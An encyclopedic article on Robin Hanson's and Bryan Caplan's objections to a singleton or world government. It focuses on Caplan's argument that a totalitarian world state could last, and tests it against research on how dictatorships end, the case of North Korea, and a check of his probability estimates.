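# Libertarian economists' objections to singletons and centralized catastrophe prevention

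## What a singleton is, and what these economists object to

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level and no rival able to challenge it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into political use in the early 2000s while working on existential risks, which are dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He and some other writers on those risks hold that humanity may need such an agency, or something close to it, to survive technologies that separate states cannot control. Several libertarian-leaning economists, chiefly Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan of George Mason University, object that the agency could itself be an existential catastrophe.

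Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, gives the agency two defining powers. It can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart could all hold these powers. Bostrom also counts a moral code that has spread everywhere, if its followers favour one another and can enforce compliance well enough to make joining worthwhile for everyone else.

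A world government is one state, or one federation with binding powers, that rules all countries. This is a narrower idea than a singleton, which could also be a machine that enforced a few background rules and had no ministries or parliament. Some world governments would also not be singletons. Bostrom's example is a government of the whole Earth that has independent space colonies within reach. A remark by Caplan implies another example. In *Reflections on the Brook-Caplan Anarcho-Capitalism Debate*, a blog post about whether private firms could replace the state, he writes that world government only appears to supply a final arbiter of disputes, because civil war is always possible. A world government that could lose a civil war fails the first half of Bostrom's definition of a singleton. To meet it, the government would need enough surveillance and force to defeat any conspiracy, which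 are the powers these economists fear most.

### The case for central control

Economists call protection from a global catastrophe a public good because nobody can exclude others from it and one country's benefit doesn't reduce another's. A country that pays to reduce the danger bears the whole cost but gets only part of the gain, so each country would rather let others pay. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*, blames this free-riding for powerful states' failure to deal with climate change, terrorism and humanitarian emergencies.

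Arms races make matters worse because they put countries that show restraint at a disadvantage. Suppose two countries can each build or forgo a dangerous new weapon. A country that forgoes it loses military advantage worth 6 units but lowers the danger of catastrophe by an amount worth 4 units to each country. The table gives the resulting payoffs, with country A's first. The numbers are invented.

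| | B forgoes the weapon | B builds it |
|---|---|---|
| **A forgoes the weapon** | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| **A builds it** | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

A does better by building the weapon whether B forgoes it (4 against 2) or builds it (0 against −2). B faces the same choice, so both build and get 0, although each would have preferred that both forgo the weapon and get 2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An authority that could fine any builder more than 2 units would change the result. With a fine of 3, a country that builds gets 1 if the other forgoes the weapon and −3 if the other builds, while forgoing it would bring 2 or −2. Both countries therefore forgo the weapon out of self-interest.

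Adding countries increases what each gains from universal restraint, but it doesn't make any of them more willing to act. If ten countries each received 4 units from every act of restraint, each would gain 34 if all of them showed restraint, but a country that restrained itself alone would still lose 2.

Countries that face the same choice year after year can sometimes keep an agreement not to build a weapon without any authority to enforce it, because each can threaten to start building again if the other cheats. The threat is weak if a country can build in secret, and useless if the first use of the weapon leaves nobody to retaliate. The standard example for advocates of world government is the early nuclear age. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic weapons, failed, and the United States and the Soviet Union continued their separate programmes.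 Around 1960 Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau, two American thinkers known for their realism about power politics, concluded that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* recounts that neither could say how to create one.

Many scholars favour "global governance" over a world state. They would gradually strengthen bodies such as the UN Security Council and the World Trade Organization, with the European Union as a model. The political theorist Alexander Wendt objects that such bodies cannot stop a great power that decides to use violence, which suggests a need for a central authority that can use force. Bostrom later strengthened the case for such an authority with his vulnerable world hypothesis, that continued technological development will at some point make devastation very likely unless policing and global governance become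 far stronger.

Bostrom lists several problems that a singleton could solve. They include war, evolutionary competition that has dreadful results, and a race to colonize space in which the competitors burn up resources that a coordinated civilization would have kept. The model of the space race comes from a 1998 paper by Hanson, who is better known as an opponent of singletons.

### What the economists bring against it

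The payoff table leaves out the authority that collects the fines. Somebody has to run it, and somebody has to stop it from turning on the countries it polices. Suppose that each country gains 2 units if the authority behaves well and loses L units if it becomes tyrannical, which happens with probability p. Creating the authority is then worthwhile only if 2(1 − p) is greater than pL, which means that p must be lower than 2/(2 + L). If the loss from tyranny is 98 units, the chance of tyranny must be below 2 per cent. Someone who expects uncontrolled technology to kill a great many people might put the gain at 50 units instead of 2, and the acceptable chance of tyranny would then rise to about 34 per cent. Two people can therefore accept the same reasoning and disagree about whether to create the authority, because they estimate the gain, the loss or the probability differently.

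The fear that a world state is likely to become a tyranny is much older than this dispute. Immanuel Kant, in his plan for perpetual peace, stopped short of recommending one for this reason. In a world of many states, foreign powers can remove a tyrant, and his subjects can flee or find support abroad for a revolt. None of this would be possible under a single state. The political scientist Daniel Deudney replies that governments often justify repression by pointing to foreign enemies, and a world government would have none. His reply has some merit, since governments have used wars to justify conscription, martial law and censorship. But a world government whose purpose was to stop people from building forbidden weapons would have a permanent reason to search for them, and it could describe almost any opponent as a suspect.

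The economists build on Kant's fear with tools from their own discipline, including public choice theory, which James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed from the early 1960s and later taught at George Mason. Buchanan and Tullock assumed that officials, like shopkeepers, pursue their own ends, which for an official may be re-election, a larger budget or more power. An agency charged with preventing catastrophe grows when people are frightened, and its staff know more about the supposed dangers than anyone who might oversee them. National agencies have the same incentives, but a world agency would have no foreign counterpart for the public to compare it with.

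Caplan holds an unusual version of this view. In *Intellectual Autobiography of Bryan Caplan*, he complains that economists have blamed special interests too much for bad policy. He thinks voters themselves want bad policies, because a single vote almost never decides an election, so a voter loses nothing by being wrong. If so, elections would be a poor safeguard in a world republic. Caplan also argues that politics attracts people who lust for power, that the greedy people drawn to markets are much safer, and that even a minimal state tends to grow back into a large one. His evidence for this last claim is thin, as he partly admits, because history contains no strong examples of either a minimal state or a stateless market order. He relies on approximations, the United States around 1880 and Iceland around the year 1000.

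Another objection concerns what a central authority could know. Friedrich Hayek argued in the 1940s that the knowledge an economy runs on is dispersed among millions of people, and that much of it never reaches central planners. For example, one person knows that a machine is idle, and another knows that a customer can wait. Prices let people act on such facts without anyone collecting them. A world regulator of dangerous technology would have to decide which research to forbid without the help of prices, and it would surely forbid some harmless research. Hayek's argument is limited here, though, because no market puts a price on human extinction, which nobody would survive to be paid for. The argument gives reason to doubt a central authority's competence, but that alone is not a reason to trust competing states with the same danger.

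Hanson has spent much of his career on a partial remedy, prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the odds combine what the bettors know. He began working on them in 1988, according to his university page, *Robin D. Hanson*. The page also mentions "futarchy", his proposed form of government, in which people would vote on goals and betting markets would choose the policies expected to reach them.

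Exit, the ability of people and capital to leave one government's territory for another's, protects even those who stay, because rulers who fear losing taxpayers have a reason to treat them better. Immigration controls already weaken it, and Caplan, whose university page lists a book called *Open Borders* among his works, is a prominent opponent of such controls. A singleton would abolish exit, except by leaving the planet. Exit does little against harms that cross borders. Caplan grants that smaller governments mean more cross-border disputes, and gives the example of a thief who robs a bank in Luxembourg and flees to Belgium. He thinks neighbouring governments or private firms can settle such cases amicably. That may work for a robbery, but an engineered plague could kill the people who would need to reach a settlement.

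Separate governments also learn from one another's mistakes. Caplan recalls being struck as a teenager by the libertarian argument that delaying approval of good drugs kills far more people than approving useless or harmful ones. The victims of delay are hard to see, but they become easier to see when a neighboring country has approved the drug and its patients recover. A worldwide ban would remove that comparison, so a mistaken ban could last for generations without anyone being able to measure the harm. The obvious objection is that governments can learn this way only if people survive the mistakes.

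Bostrom had conceded much of this before the economists argued it. He observed that a badly run state may lose ground to its competitors, be invaded, see its people emigrate, or reform by copying more successful societies, and that none of these corrections would operate in a bad singleton. He suggested that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within its borders. That would preserve some learning, but the variety would last only as long as the singleton allowed it. Bostrom still thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton, and he warned that surveillance and mind-control technology might make one permanently stable.

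### The people, and what they call themselves

Bostrom and the economists who object to singletons came from similar intellectual circles. In the 1990s Bostrom and Hanson both belonged to the Extropians' mailing list, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a leading theorist of the danger from superintelligent AI. The Extropians hoped to improve human biology radically through technology, and their politics were largely libertarian. A member recalled in *Call To Libertarians* that the early list's founding principles included "spontaneous order", the idea, central to Hayek, that useful arrangements can arise without anyone planning them. So Bostrom came to the idea of a singleton from a community inclined to distrust it. As a graduate student at Princeton, Caplan belonged to other lists, devoted to libertarianism, anarchism and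 the novelist Ayn Rand's philosophy. He then joined George Mason, partly through the economist Tyler Cowen, whose critique of private law he had disputed as a student. His colleagues there included Hanson, a former research programmer at Lockheed and NASA with degrees in physics and philosophy and a doctorate in social science.

The critics of central control wrote and spoke at the invitation of the people they criticized. In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied existential risk until it closed on 16 April 2024, after years of friction with the university (described at length in Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*). Hanson was a research associate there until it closed. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of its first researchers, records that the institute helped start the blog *Overcoming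 Bias* in November 2006. It began as a group blog, gave rise to the forum LessWrong, and later became Hanson's own. In July 2008 the institute held a conference in Oxford and launched the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković and which contains Caplan's chapter on the danger of a totalitarian world state. The programme of the *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* lists lectures by Hanson and Yudkowsky.

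"Libertarian" fits Caplan better than Hanson. On Econlib in 2007, Caplan said that, setting consequences aside, he was "a staunch libertarian", and he defends anarcho-capitalism, the view that competing private firms should supply even police and courts. Hanson has said he leans libertarian and often agrees with libertarians on policy, but he rejects their strict moral doctrine. He judges laws by economic efficiency, roughly how well they give people what they are willing to pay for, and he sees no merit in making almost everyone worse off to honour traditional rules about property.

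Caplan and Hanson debated the difference in public on 14 April 2009. In his opening statement, which he reprints in *The Caplan-Hanson Debate*, Caplan charged that Hanson's standard would approve an atrocity if enough people were willing to pay for it. His own rule was that using violence against others or taking their property is normally wrong. He stressed the word "normally", pointing out that everyone breathes carbon dioxide onto other people without their consent, and that the fact that we would all die if we stopped is a pretty good reason to allow it.

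Because of that exception, Caplan's rule would allow a world authority if extinction really were the alternative, and Hanson's calculation might well come out in favour of one. So neither economist can dismiss the proposal on principle, and each has to show that the authority would probably do more harm than the dangers it removed, or that a less drastic arrangement could deal with those dangers.

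## Caplan's argument that a totalitarian world state could last, 2005 to 2008

Caplan argued against a world authority in a chapter that Bostrom and Ćirković had invited him to write. He previewed it in a post on Econlib (2005), three years before the book came out. He said there that most of the other contributors were natural scientists who studied risks such as asteroids and nuclear war. His own subject was a world government that turned totalitarian and stayed that way.

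In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) asks whether the short lives of the main totalitarian regimes were inherent or accidental. If such regimes always collapse within a few decades, they probably don't belong in a book about global catastrophic risks. If they ended through bad luck or avoidable mistakes, a later regime could learn from them and last indefinitely. There are few cases, and Caplan counts the linked collapses across the Soviet bloc as roughly one case. He still thinks most of the evidence points to accident.

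### Totalitarian and authoritarian regimes

Caplan defines a totalitarian regime as a dictatorship that tries to control every area of life in order to remake human behaviour. Authoritarian rulers mainly want to keep power, and can tolerate much of private life as long as it doesn't threaten them. Caplan puts the number of civilians killed by totalitarian governments at over 100 million, with about 65 million in Maoist China, 25 million under the Nazis and 20 million in the Soviet Union. He argues that the rulers could have kept power with a small fraction of this violence, and that most of it served to turn ordinary, selfish people into willing servants of the state. People do not want to change that much, so the rulers have to threaten them, and the threats are credible only if they are carried out on a huge scale.

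The historian Richard Pipes listed the usual features of totalitarian regimes: an all-embracing official ideology, a single party under a leader, police terror, party control of communications and the armed forces, and central command of the economy. Caplan traces each feature to the aim of remaking people. Command of the economy, for example, makes citizens depend on the state for their living and leaves no rich rivals to the party.

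The founders of totalitarian movements are usually sincere, but many later members join for the privileges, and in time the leaders care more about keeping control than about changing anyone. A regime can therefore stop being totalitarian without losing power. Caplan thinks this happened in China, which he describes as authoritarian after Mao.

### Why the regimes ended

Caplan's clearest example of a totalitarian regime ending by accident is Nazi Germany, which lasted less than thirteen years and fell only because it lost a war. He sees no serious opposition inside the country once Hitler was dictator, and he points out that the generals wanted a less aggressive policy, so nobody was pushing Hitler into war. He concludes that Hitler could have ruled for life if he had been more cautious abroad. German officers did try to kill Hitler in July 1944, although by then the war was going badly.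 Caplan's argument also moves too quickly past the fact that conquest in the east was central to Hitler's programme. A Nazi regime content with its existing borders would have been rather different. If totalitarian ideologies tend to lead to wars of conquest, defeat is not wholly an accident. A world state, however, would have no foreign army to defeat it.

Stalin and Mao avoided Hitler's mistake and ruled until they died. Their regimes then ran into what Caplan calls the problem of succession, the difficulty of ensuring that each new leader is as committed as the last. Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to replace Stalin, kept the basic structure of the Soviet state but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. He also acknowledged that Stalin had been a tyrant, which demoralized loyal Communists at home and abroad. The colleagues who later removed Khrushchev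 silenced discussion of the party's crimes but did not bring back mass murder. As they aged, they found it harder to fill the top post with a reliable veteran of the Stalin years, and in 1985 they chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54. His moderate reforms led to much larger changes, and by the end of 1991 the Soviet Union had collapsed. China changed course faster. Within a few years of Mao's death in 1976, Deng Xiaoping had in effect privatized farming and reduced the place of Maoist ideology in daily life.

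Caplan argues that the timing of communist reforms contradicts the common explanation that communism changed because it did not work. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people to death, and the reforms came when conditions were comparatively good. He concludes that the regimes could have survived if they had kept the old policies, but the new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. The regimes could also have chosen those leaders more carefully. The Politburo could have considered only hard-liners in 1985, and Mao could have killed Deng along with everyone else he suspected of favouring capitalism.

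The timing shows that misery alone doesn't bring down a regime of this kind, but poor performance may still have contributed to the reforms. A leader may decide to fix a failing economy even without public pressure. George Anderson, a former Canadian deputy minister, writes that Gorbachev hoped his reforms would address deep political and economic weaknesses.

### The isolation dilemma

Caplan's own explanation for the leaders' change of heart is that people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier. Totalitarian governments limited contact with foreigners, but the news still got in. The next leader would come from among the senior officials, who were the most likely to see the outside world for themselves and therefore the most likely to lose faith.

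A regime can protect its future leaders by cutting the country off from the outside world, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. But totalitarian states already have trouble learning. Subordinates are afraid to report bad news because warning of a disaster can look disloyal. Caplan cites Stalin's refusal to believe the evidence that Hitler was about to invade. If such a state also stops borrowing ideas from abroad, it will fall behind, perhaps so far that foreign powers can remove the regime at little risk to themselves. Caplan thinks isolation might prolong a regime's rule by a few generations. Authoritarian regimes have less of a problem, because many provide a tolerable life and can let their people see other countries without much harm to morale.

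A totalitarian world state would not face the dilemma. Its officials would have no freer society to visit, and its economy could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even make it safer, because a ruler who forbids all change doesn't have to work out which changes are dangerous. The same holds to a lesser degree for a world divided among a few totalitarian blocs, as in George Orwell's novel *1984*. Each bloc would only have to keep up with other stagnant societies, and Caplan borrows Orwell's suggestion that permanent war would help them maintain their ideological fervour. The main danger to such a system would be secession, because each new country might liberalize and make the rest look bad.

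Of Caplan's cases, foreign comparisons explain Gorbachev better than Khrushchev, who didn't need to see a richer country to know what Stalin had done to the party's own members. Stalin's surviving colleagues had a selfish reason to end the purges, because they might have been killed next. Officials of a world state would have the same reason to stop a murderous leader's successor from continuing the purges. They might well turn the state into a milder dictatorship, which the lack of any outside world could then help to preserve.

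### Technology and the choice of successors

Caplan counts any technology that helps to solve the succession problem as a risk factor for lasting totalitarianism. He gives surveillance surprisingly little weight. He agrees that the two-way television sets in *1984* would make dissidents easier to find, but totalitarian regimes were already extremely stable while their leaders remained committed. The later Soviet Union kept a whole population afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The threat to the system came from sceptics inside the party who said all the right things until they reached the top, so watching their behaviour would not have exposed them.

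Caplan suggests that mind-reading might help a totalitarian state last, since party officials could use brain scans to screen out candidates with private doubts. Drugs might make people docile without making them noticeably less productive. A regime could also exclude people from the party if their genes inclined them towards independent thinking, or prevent their birth through sterilization and selective abortion. At the extreme, it could breed loyal citizens in test tubes and raise them in state orphanages. To show that this is possible, Caplan points out that political orientation has a significant genetic component. That is weak support, because a trait can be partly inherited across a population and still be very hard to predict in one person. A reader of the 2005 post told him that the genetic engineering looked very improbable and that selective breeding was out of the question.

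Extending leaders' lives would be simpler than making succession reliable, because it would make succession rare. Caplan finds it reasonable to believe that Stalin and Mao would still be in power if medicine had kept them in peak condition. Since 2020, other writers have asked whether AI could also solve the succession problem.

Caplan addresses the objection that technology has so far helped the opponents of totalitarianism, since photocopiers and fax machines let people behind the Iron Curtain learn about the outside world and organize. He replies that we can infer little about the future from the effects of past technology. He also grants that drugs and genetic engineering might make totalitarianism less violent, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, because a regime does not need to terrorize people who want to obey.

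Caplan doesn't propose banning any of this research, because he argues that bans are hard to enforce where there is market demand and that the benefits are enormous. He calls it "madness" to make everyone die of old age to avert a small risk from the secret police in 1,000 years. He recommends freedom for individuals and heavy scrutiny of government. Parents who could choose their children's genes would want healthier and smarter children but would disagree about most other traits, so the population would stay varied. A government with the same power might start by screening out violent temperaments and go on to screen for conformity.

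The remedy would do the most good in countries that are already free, where courts and newspapers can scrutinize the government. It offers little help against a dictator who extends his life with the same longevity treatments that everyone else can buy.

### The political road to a world state

Caplan regards movement towards world government as the most dangerous political development, although he thinks it would take centuries. When he wrote, countries were splitting more often than merging. But the members of the European Union had given up a surprising amount of sovereignty without being conquered, and he expected other regions to copy them. Trading blocs might grow into political unions, which might eventually merge. Fear of shared dangers would speed this up. A world environmental agency with enough power to do its job would have to direct much of each member's economic policy and could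 become the core of a government.

Caplan expects any world government to begin democratically, but he sees at least a modest chance that it would later become totalitarian. Bostrom suggested to him that a country with a breakthrough in nanotechnology or AI might instead subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan considers this highly implausible because he expects modern communications to spread the breakthrough before that country could rearrange world politics.

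Caplan also fears radical ideologies, particularly the belief that the world faces a grave danger that only great sacrifices can avert. Some warnings about existential risk fit that description, and Caplan says that preventing other catastrophes may make totalitarianism more likely. The journalist Robert Wright had asked whether people would rather lose sovereignty over their freezers, which international inspectors might search for anthrax, or over their lives. Caplan calls this "best-case thinking" because it ignores the risk that the body employing the inspectors might become totalitarian. He would keep many separate governments, which could trade freely without uniting. He also wants historians to teach the connection between centralized power and totalitarianism, as they have taught the connection between racial hatred and genocide.

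### How dictatorships end

Political scientists have since collected far more cases than Caplan had. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012, and summarize the results in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*. The regime was still in power a year later in 87 per cent of cases, and five years later in 76 per cent. When leaders left in other ways, such as coups, revolts or term limits, only 43 per cent of regimes survived the first year. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor explain that the officials around a dead ruler had chosen to support him, and would endanger their own privileges by fighting over his job.

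This makes succession look less dangerous than Caplan suggests, but survival is defined loosely here. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz count a regime as persisting if someone from the same leadership group takes over. By that standard the Soviet regime survived Stalin and the Chinese regime survived Mao. Caplan is asking about the new leader's commitment, and some evidence supports him. In *After Putin* (2022), Kendall-Taylor and Frantz examined non-monarchical dictatorships between 1992 and 2019 and found that repression tends to ease in the five years after a leader goes. It eased most after leaders who had ruled for 20 years or more, especially those who had concentrated power in their own hands.

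They caution that long-serving rulers become more repressive towards the end of their rule, so some of the easing may be only a return to normal. The easing can also reverse, as it did in the Soviet Union under Leonid Brezhnev, and it does not usually bring freedom. In the year after a ruler of 20 years or more left office, the old regime was still in place in 45 per cent of cases, a new dictatorship had replaced it in 31 per cent, and the country had become a democracy in 24 per cent.

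Even a regime that handles succession well would struggle to last for many centuries. When rulers died in office, 22 per cent of highly personal dictatorships collapsed, against 6 per cent of those with stronger institutions. If a regime faced that 6 per cent risk at each leader's death and each leader ruled for 25 years, it would go through 40 successions in 1,000 years, and its chance of surviving them all would be 0.94^40, or about 8 per cent. If each leader ruled for 200 years, there would be only five successions, and the chance would rise to about 73 per cent. The calculation leaves out every other cause of collapse and assumes that the risk never changes, but it shows why longer lives matter so much to Caplan's argument.

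His claim that these regimes can survive terrible performance has stronger support. In *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way compare regimes born of violent social revolution with all other autocracies since 1900. They report that 71 per cent of the revolutionary regimes lasted 30 years or more, against 19 per cent of the others. Many of the revolutionary regimes lasted that long despite famine, economic collapse or military disaster. Stalin, for example, had refused to prepare for a German invasion. In June 1941, with German armies deep in Soviet territory, a few Politburo members went uninvited to his country house. They left him in charge, though by one account he had seemed to expect arrest.

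Levitsky and Way attribute this durability to the wars that revolutions provoke. A regime that survives them emerges with a united leadership, a loyal army and police force, and no independent organizations that could lead a revolt. Later leaders have not fought in those wars, which may be another reason why the Soviet party struggled to replace the Stalin generation. The underlying study, Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues' *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*, covers regimes from 1900 to 2015. According to The World's *Revolutions and lasting change* (2020), the revolutionary regimes lasted nearly 40 years on average and the others 15. Forty years is far short of the 1,000 that Caplan had in mind when he gave a lasting totalitarian world state a 5 per cent chance.

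### North Korea

Caplan names two isolated regimes, Albania and North Korea. Albania's ended much as he would expect. Its founder, Enver Hoxha, died in 1985, and Communist rule fell in 1991, soon after it fell elsewhere in Eastern Europe. North Korea's has lasted since 1948, longer than the Soviet Union did. Power passed from Kim Il Sung to his son in 1994 and to his grandson, Kim Jong Un, in 2011, with no known public resistance either time, according to Associated Press' *'Like gods reigning over humans'* (2026). South Korea's intelligence service believes a third handover is being prepared, to a daughter who is about 13, according to ABC News' *S. Korea trying to learn if Kim Jong Un has a son* (2026).

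The North Korean regime still tries to control ordinary life in detail. A woman who fled in 2023 said some North Koreans resent the daughter's long hair and high heels, which other teenagers are not allowed to wear (Outlook India, *Kim Ju Ae*).

North Korea has relied on a family to manage these successions, without brain scans or genetic selection. A personality cult around the Kims' "Paektu bloodline" dominates daily life, according to The Straits Times' *North Korean leader Kim Jong Un's daughter believed to have younger sibling*. An heir who rules because he descends from the founder can hardly denounce him, as Khrushchev denounced Stalin, without damaging his own claim to rule.

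Dynasties also have weaknesses. One reader of Caplan's 2005 post objected that the children of a formidable founder tend to be less formidable. Some experts doubt that elderly North Korean officials would take orders from a female heir, and if she married and left power to her child, it would pass to another family. Others think that Kim Jong Un, at 42, is too young to name an heir because doing so could weaken his position. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor found that most autocrats avoid naming a successor for much the same reason.

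Foreign contact has less uniform effects than Caplan supposed. Tae Yongho, a senior diplomat at the North Korean embassy in London, lost faith in the way Caplan describes and defected in 2016 rather than raise his children in North Korea. Kim Jong Un reportedly went to school in Switzerland, but he stood to inherit the country, and he came home and kept the system going. North Korea's isolation is also incomplete, since defectors keep in touch with people inside over smuggled phones. *Kim says North Korea seeks security, not supremacy* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) describes Kim personally receiving new ambassadors, including Russia's, in November 2026.

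Isolation has kept North Korea poor, as Caplan would predict, and Tae warns that another hereditary succession could leave it further behind. But Caplan's dilemma also requires that a backward regime become easy to remove, and North Korea has nuclear weapons, so even far richer neighbours cannot overthrow it at little risk. The regime is only in its third generation and has not yet outlived the few generations he allowed. Still, its survival suggests that a totalitarian state may not need to rule the world to last. That supports his fear of stable totalitarianism but weakens his case that a divided world prevents it, although division has confined this regime to 26 million people.

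### A state with no enemies

All these regimes had foreign enemies, and a world state would not, which would remove one common cause of collapse. Foreign armies helped destroy the shortest-lived revolutionary regimes, including the Hungarian Soviet Republic of 1919 and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. But Levitsky and Way think outside threats also held the surviving regimes together. Where revolutionaries softened their programme to avoid a violent reaction, as in Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau, their leaders ended up divided and the army eventually overthrew them.

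A world government that formed peacefully, as Caplan expects, would have no founding war or foreign threat to unite its leaders. It might invent internal enemies, as Stalin did, but Stalin also had real foreign enemies to point to. Its provinces might also break away, and by Caplan's own reasoning, a single free province would again give people under the world government a freer society to compare with their own.

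Another reader of the 2005 post, Tim Worstall, offered ancient Egypt as a precedent because the state had lasted for thousands of years with little outside pressure to change. But Egypt broke apart several times in those years, and the pharaohs did not try to remake human nature. Egypt is better evidence that authoritarian rule can last, which Caplan had already granted, than that totalitarian rule can.

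## Caplan's probabilities and the first replies

Near the end of his chapter, Caplan estimates the probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 years. He admits that this involves guesswork, but explains that if someone calls two risks "serious" without giving probabilities, nobody can tell which one that person thinks is greater.

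| What Caplan assumes | Chance |
|---|---|
| Only what he knew when he wrote | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of countries does not fall in 1,000 years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

A 5 per cent probability spread evenly over ten centuries is about half a per cent per century. Caplan would presumably give the present century a lower probability than that, since he doesn't expect a world government soon.

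### Whether the numbers fit together

The overall risk should be the average of the risks in particular futures, weighted by the probability of each future. Suppose that the number of countries can only fall to one or not fall at all, and let x be the chance that it falls to one. Then 25x + 0.1(1 − x) = 5, so x is 4.9/24.9, or about 20 per cent. In reality the number could also fall to 50 or five. If the risk in those futures is above 0.1 per cent, the chance of a single country must be lower than 20 per cent.

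This doesn't fit well with Caplan's statement elsewhere in the chapter that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If "likely" means a chance of at least 50 per cent, the single-country futures alone add at least 12.5 percentage points to the total risk, so the total cannot be 5 per cent. Caplan could reply that a world federation might keep its member countries, so that the number never fell to one. But then some of the futures to which he gives a risk of only 0.1 per cent would contain the world government he fears. Either the 5 per cent is too low by his own reasoning or "likely" is too strong.

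The 25 per cent also covers two events, the single state becoming totalitarian and then lasting for 1,000 years. By the earlier estimate, with a 6 per cent risk at each of 40 successions, a regime has only an 8 per cent chance of lasting that long. Even if the state were certain to become totalitarian, the combined probability would be 8 per cent, unless it could become totalitarian several times. If it had an even chance of becoming totalitarian, it would need an even chance of surviving to reach 25 per cent, so the risk at each succession could be no more than about 1.7 per cent.

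Caplan expects successions to be less risky for a regime when no freer society exists, and to become rare if rulers live longer. In a podcast interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Economist Bryan Caplan thinks education is mostly pointless showing off* (2018), he gave an 80 per cent chance that Stalin would still rule the Soviet Union if Stalin's life-extension programme had worked. Robert Wiblin, the host, answered that Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute had estimated the effect of longer lives and found it moderate, because rulers often lose power before they die. Caplan replied that this rarely happens to rulers with as much control as Stalin had.

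Caplan's two figures for genetic screening both assume that cheap screening arrives, so we can't tell from them whether he thinks screening itself raises the risk. If it were certain to arrive, an overall risk of 5 per cent would imply about a 71 per cent chance that parents would control it. The difference between 3 and 10 per cent may not be entirely an effect of regulation, because a government that decides which children people may have is probably some way towards totalitarianism already.

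### How much of the risk comes from uniting

The difference between 0.1 and 25 per cent has a similar weakness, which matters more to Caplan's case. The number of countries would also fall to one if a tyranny conquered all the others, in which case the tyranny would have caused the unification. Countries that had refused to unite peacefully would not have escaped it. The 24.9-point difference therefore does not measure how much uniting the world would add to the risk.

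In a hypothetical set of 1,000 futures, 200 end with a single country. Caplan's 25 per cent risk means that in 50 of those 200, the country is a lasting totalitarian state. In the other 800 futures, the risk is 0.1 per cent. The table divides the 200 between peaceful unions and totalitarian conquests in three invented ways and assumes that every conquest lasts. Its last two columns compare the futures with a peaceful union to all the others.

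| Peaceful unions | Unions that turn totalitarian | Totalitarian conquests | Risk with a peaceful union | Risk without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 0 | 25% | 0.1% |
| 160 | 10 | 40 | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| 152 | 2 | 48 | 1.3% | 5.8% |

All three rows match Caplan's figures of 0.1, 5 and 25 per cent, but they differ on the effect of peaceful union. It adds 24.9 percentage points of risk in the top row and only 1.4 in the middle row, and it lowers the risk in the bottom row.

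In correspondence with Caplan, Bostrom suggested something like the bottom row, that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present division of the world does, for example by stopping a would-be dictator who still controlled only one province. Caplan reports the suggestion in a footnote and replies that any major move towards world government will happen democratically or not at all, so the danger is what the democracy later becomes.

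Caplan's reply assumes the top row of the table, where conquest never happens. He argues that a decisive technology would spread too fast for one power to conquer the world with it, but writers on AI have since disputed this. His estimate of the risk in a divided world is so low that a 2 per cent chance of a totalitarian power conquering the world and keeping it would raise the risk to about 20 times what he supposes.

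### What unification would have to achieve

Caplan warns that exaggerated fears of doom could become the reason for uniting the world, which could then bring a catastrophe nobody had prepared for. One of his examples is a "Green totalitarianism" that grows out of extreme pessimism about the environment. He concedes that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity really is doomed without decisive action. But he thinks history favours moderation, and often doing nothing. He writes that countries that did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century often grew rich, while those that waged "total war" on it often starved.

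Poverty is a weak analogy for extinction, because a country that neglects poverty can change its mind later. Many precautions also need no new authority. When Caplan repeated his warning on Econlib in August 2008, a reader pointed out that asteroid watchers wanted only a few tens of millions of dollars for telescopes and computers.

Caplan's concession makes it possible to calculate when unification would be worthwhile, though he doesn't do so himself. Suppose that unification increases the risk of lasting totalitarianism by 24.9 percentage points and reduces the risk of extinction by d points. Let w be the badness of lasting totalitarianism relative to extinction, so that w = 1 means they are equally bad and w = 0.1 means extinction is ten times worse. Unification is worthwhile if d is greater than 24.9w. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for an increase of 1.4 points,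 the figure from the middle row of the earlier example.

| Badness of totalitarianism relative to extinction (w) | Cut in extinction risk needed if unification adds 24.9 points | Cut needed if it adds 1.4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.25 points | 0.014 points |
| 0.1 | 2.5 points | 0.14 points |
| 0.5 | 12.5 points | 0.7 points |
| 1 | 24.9 points | 1.4 points |
| 2 | 49.8 points | 2.8 points |

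Unification cannot remove more risk than exists, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent could accept an increase of 24.9 percentage points only if w were below about 0.4 and unification removed nearly all of the danger. If w is above about 4, no reduction in the chance of extinction is large enough to justify that increase.

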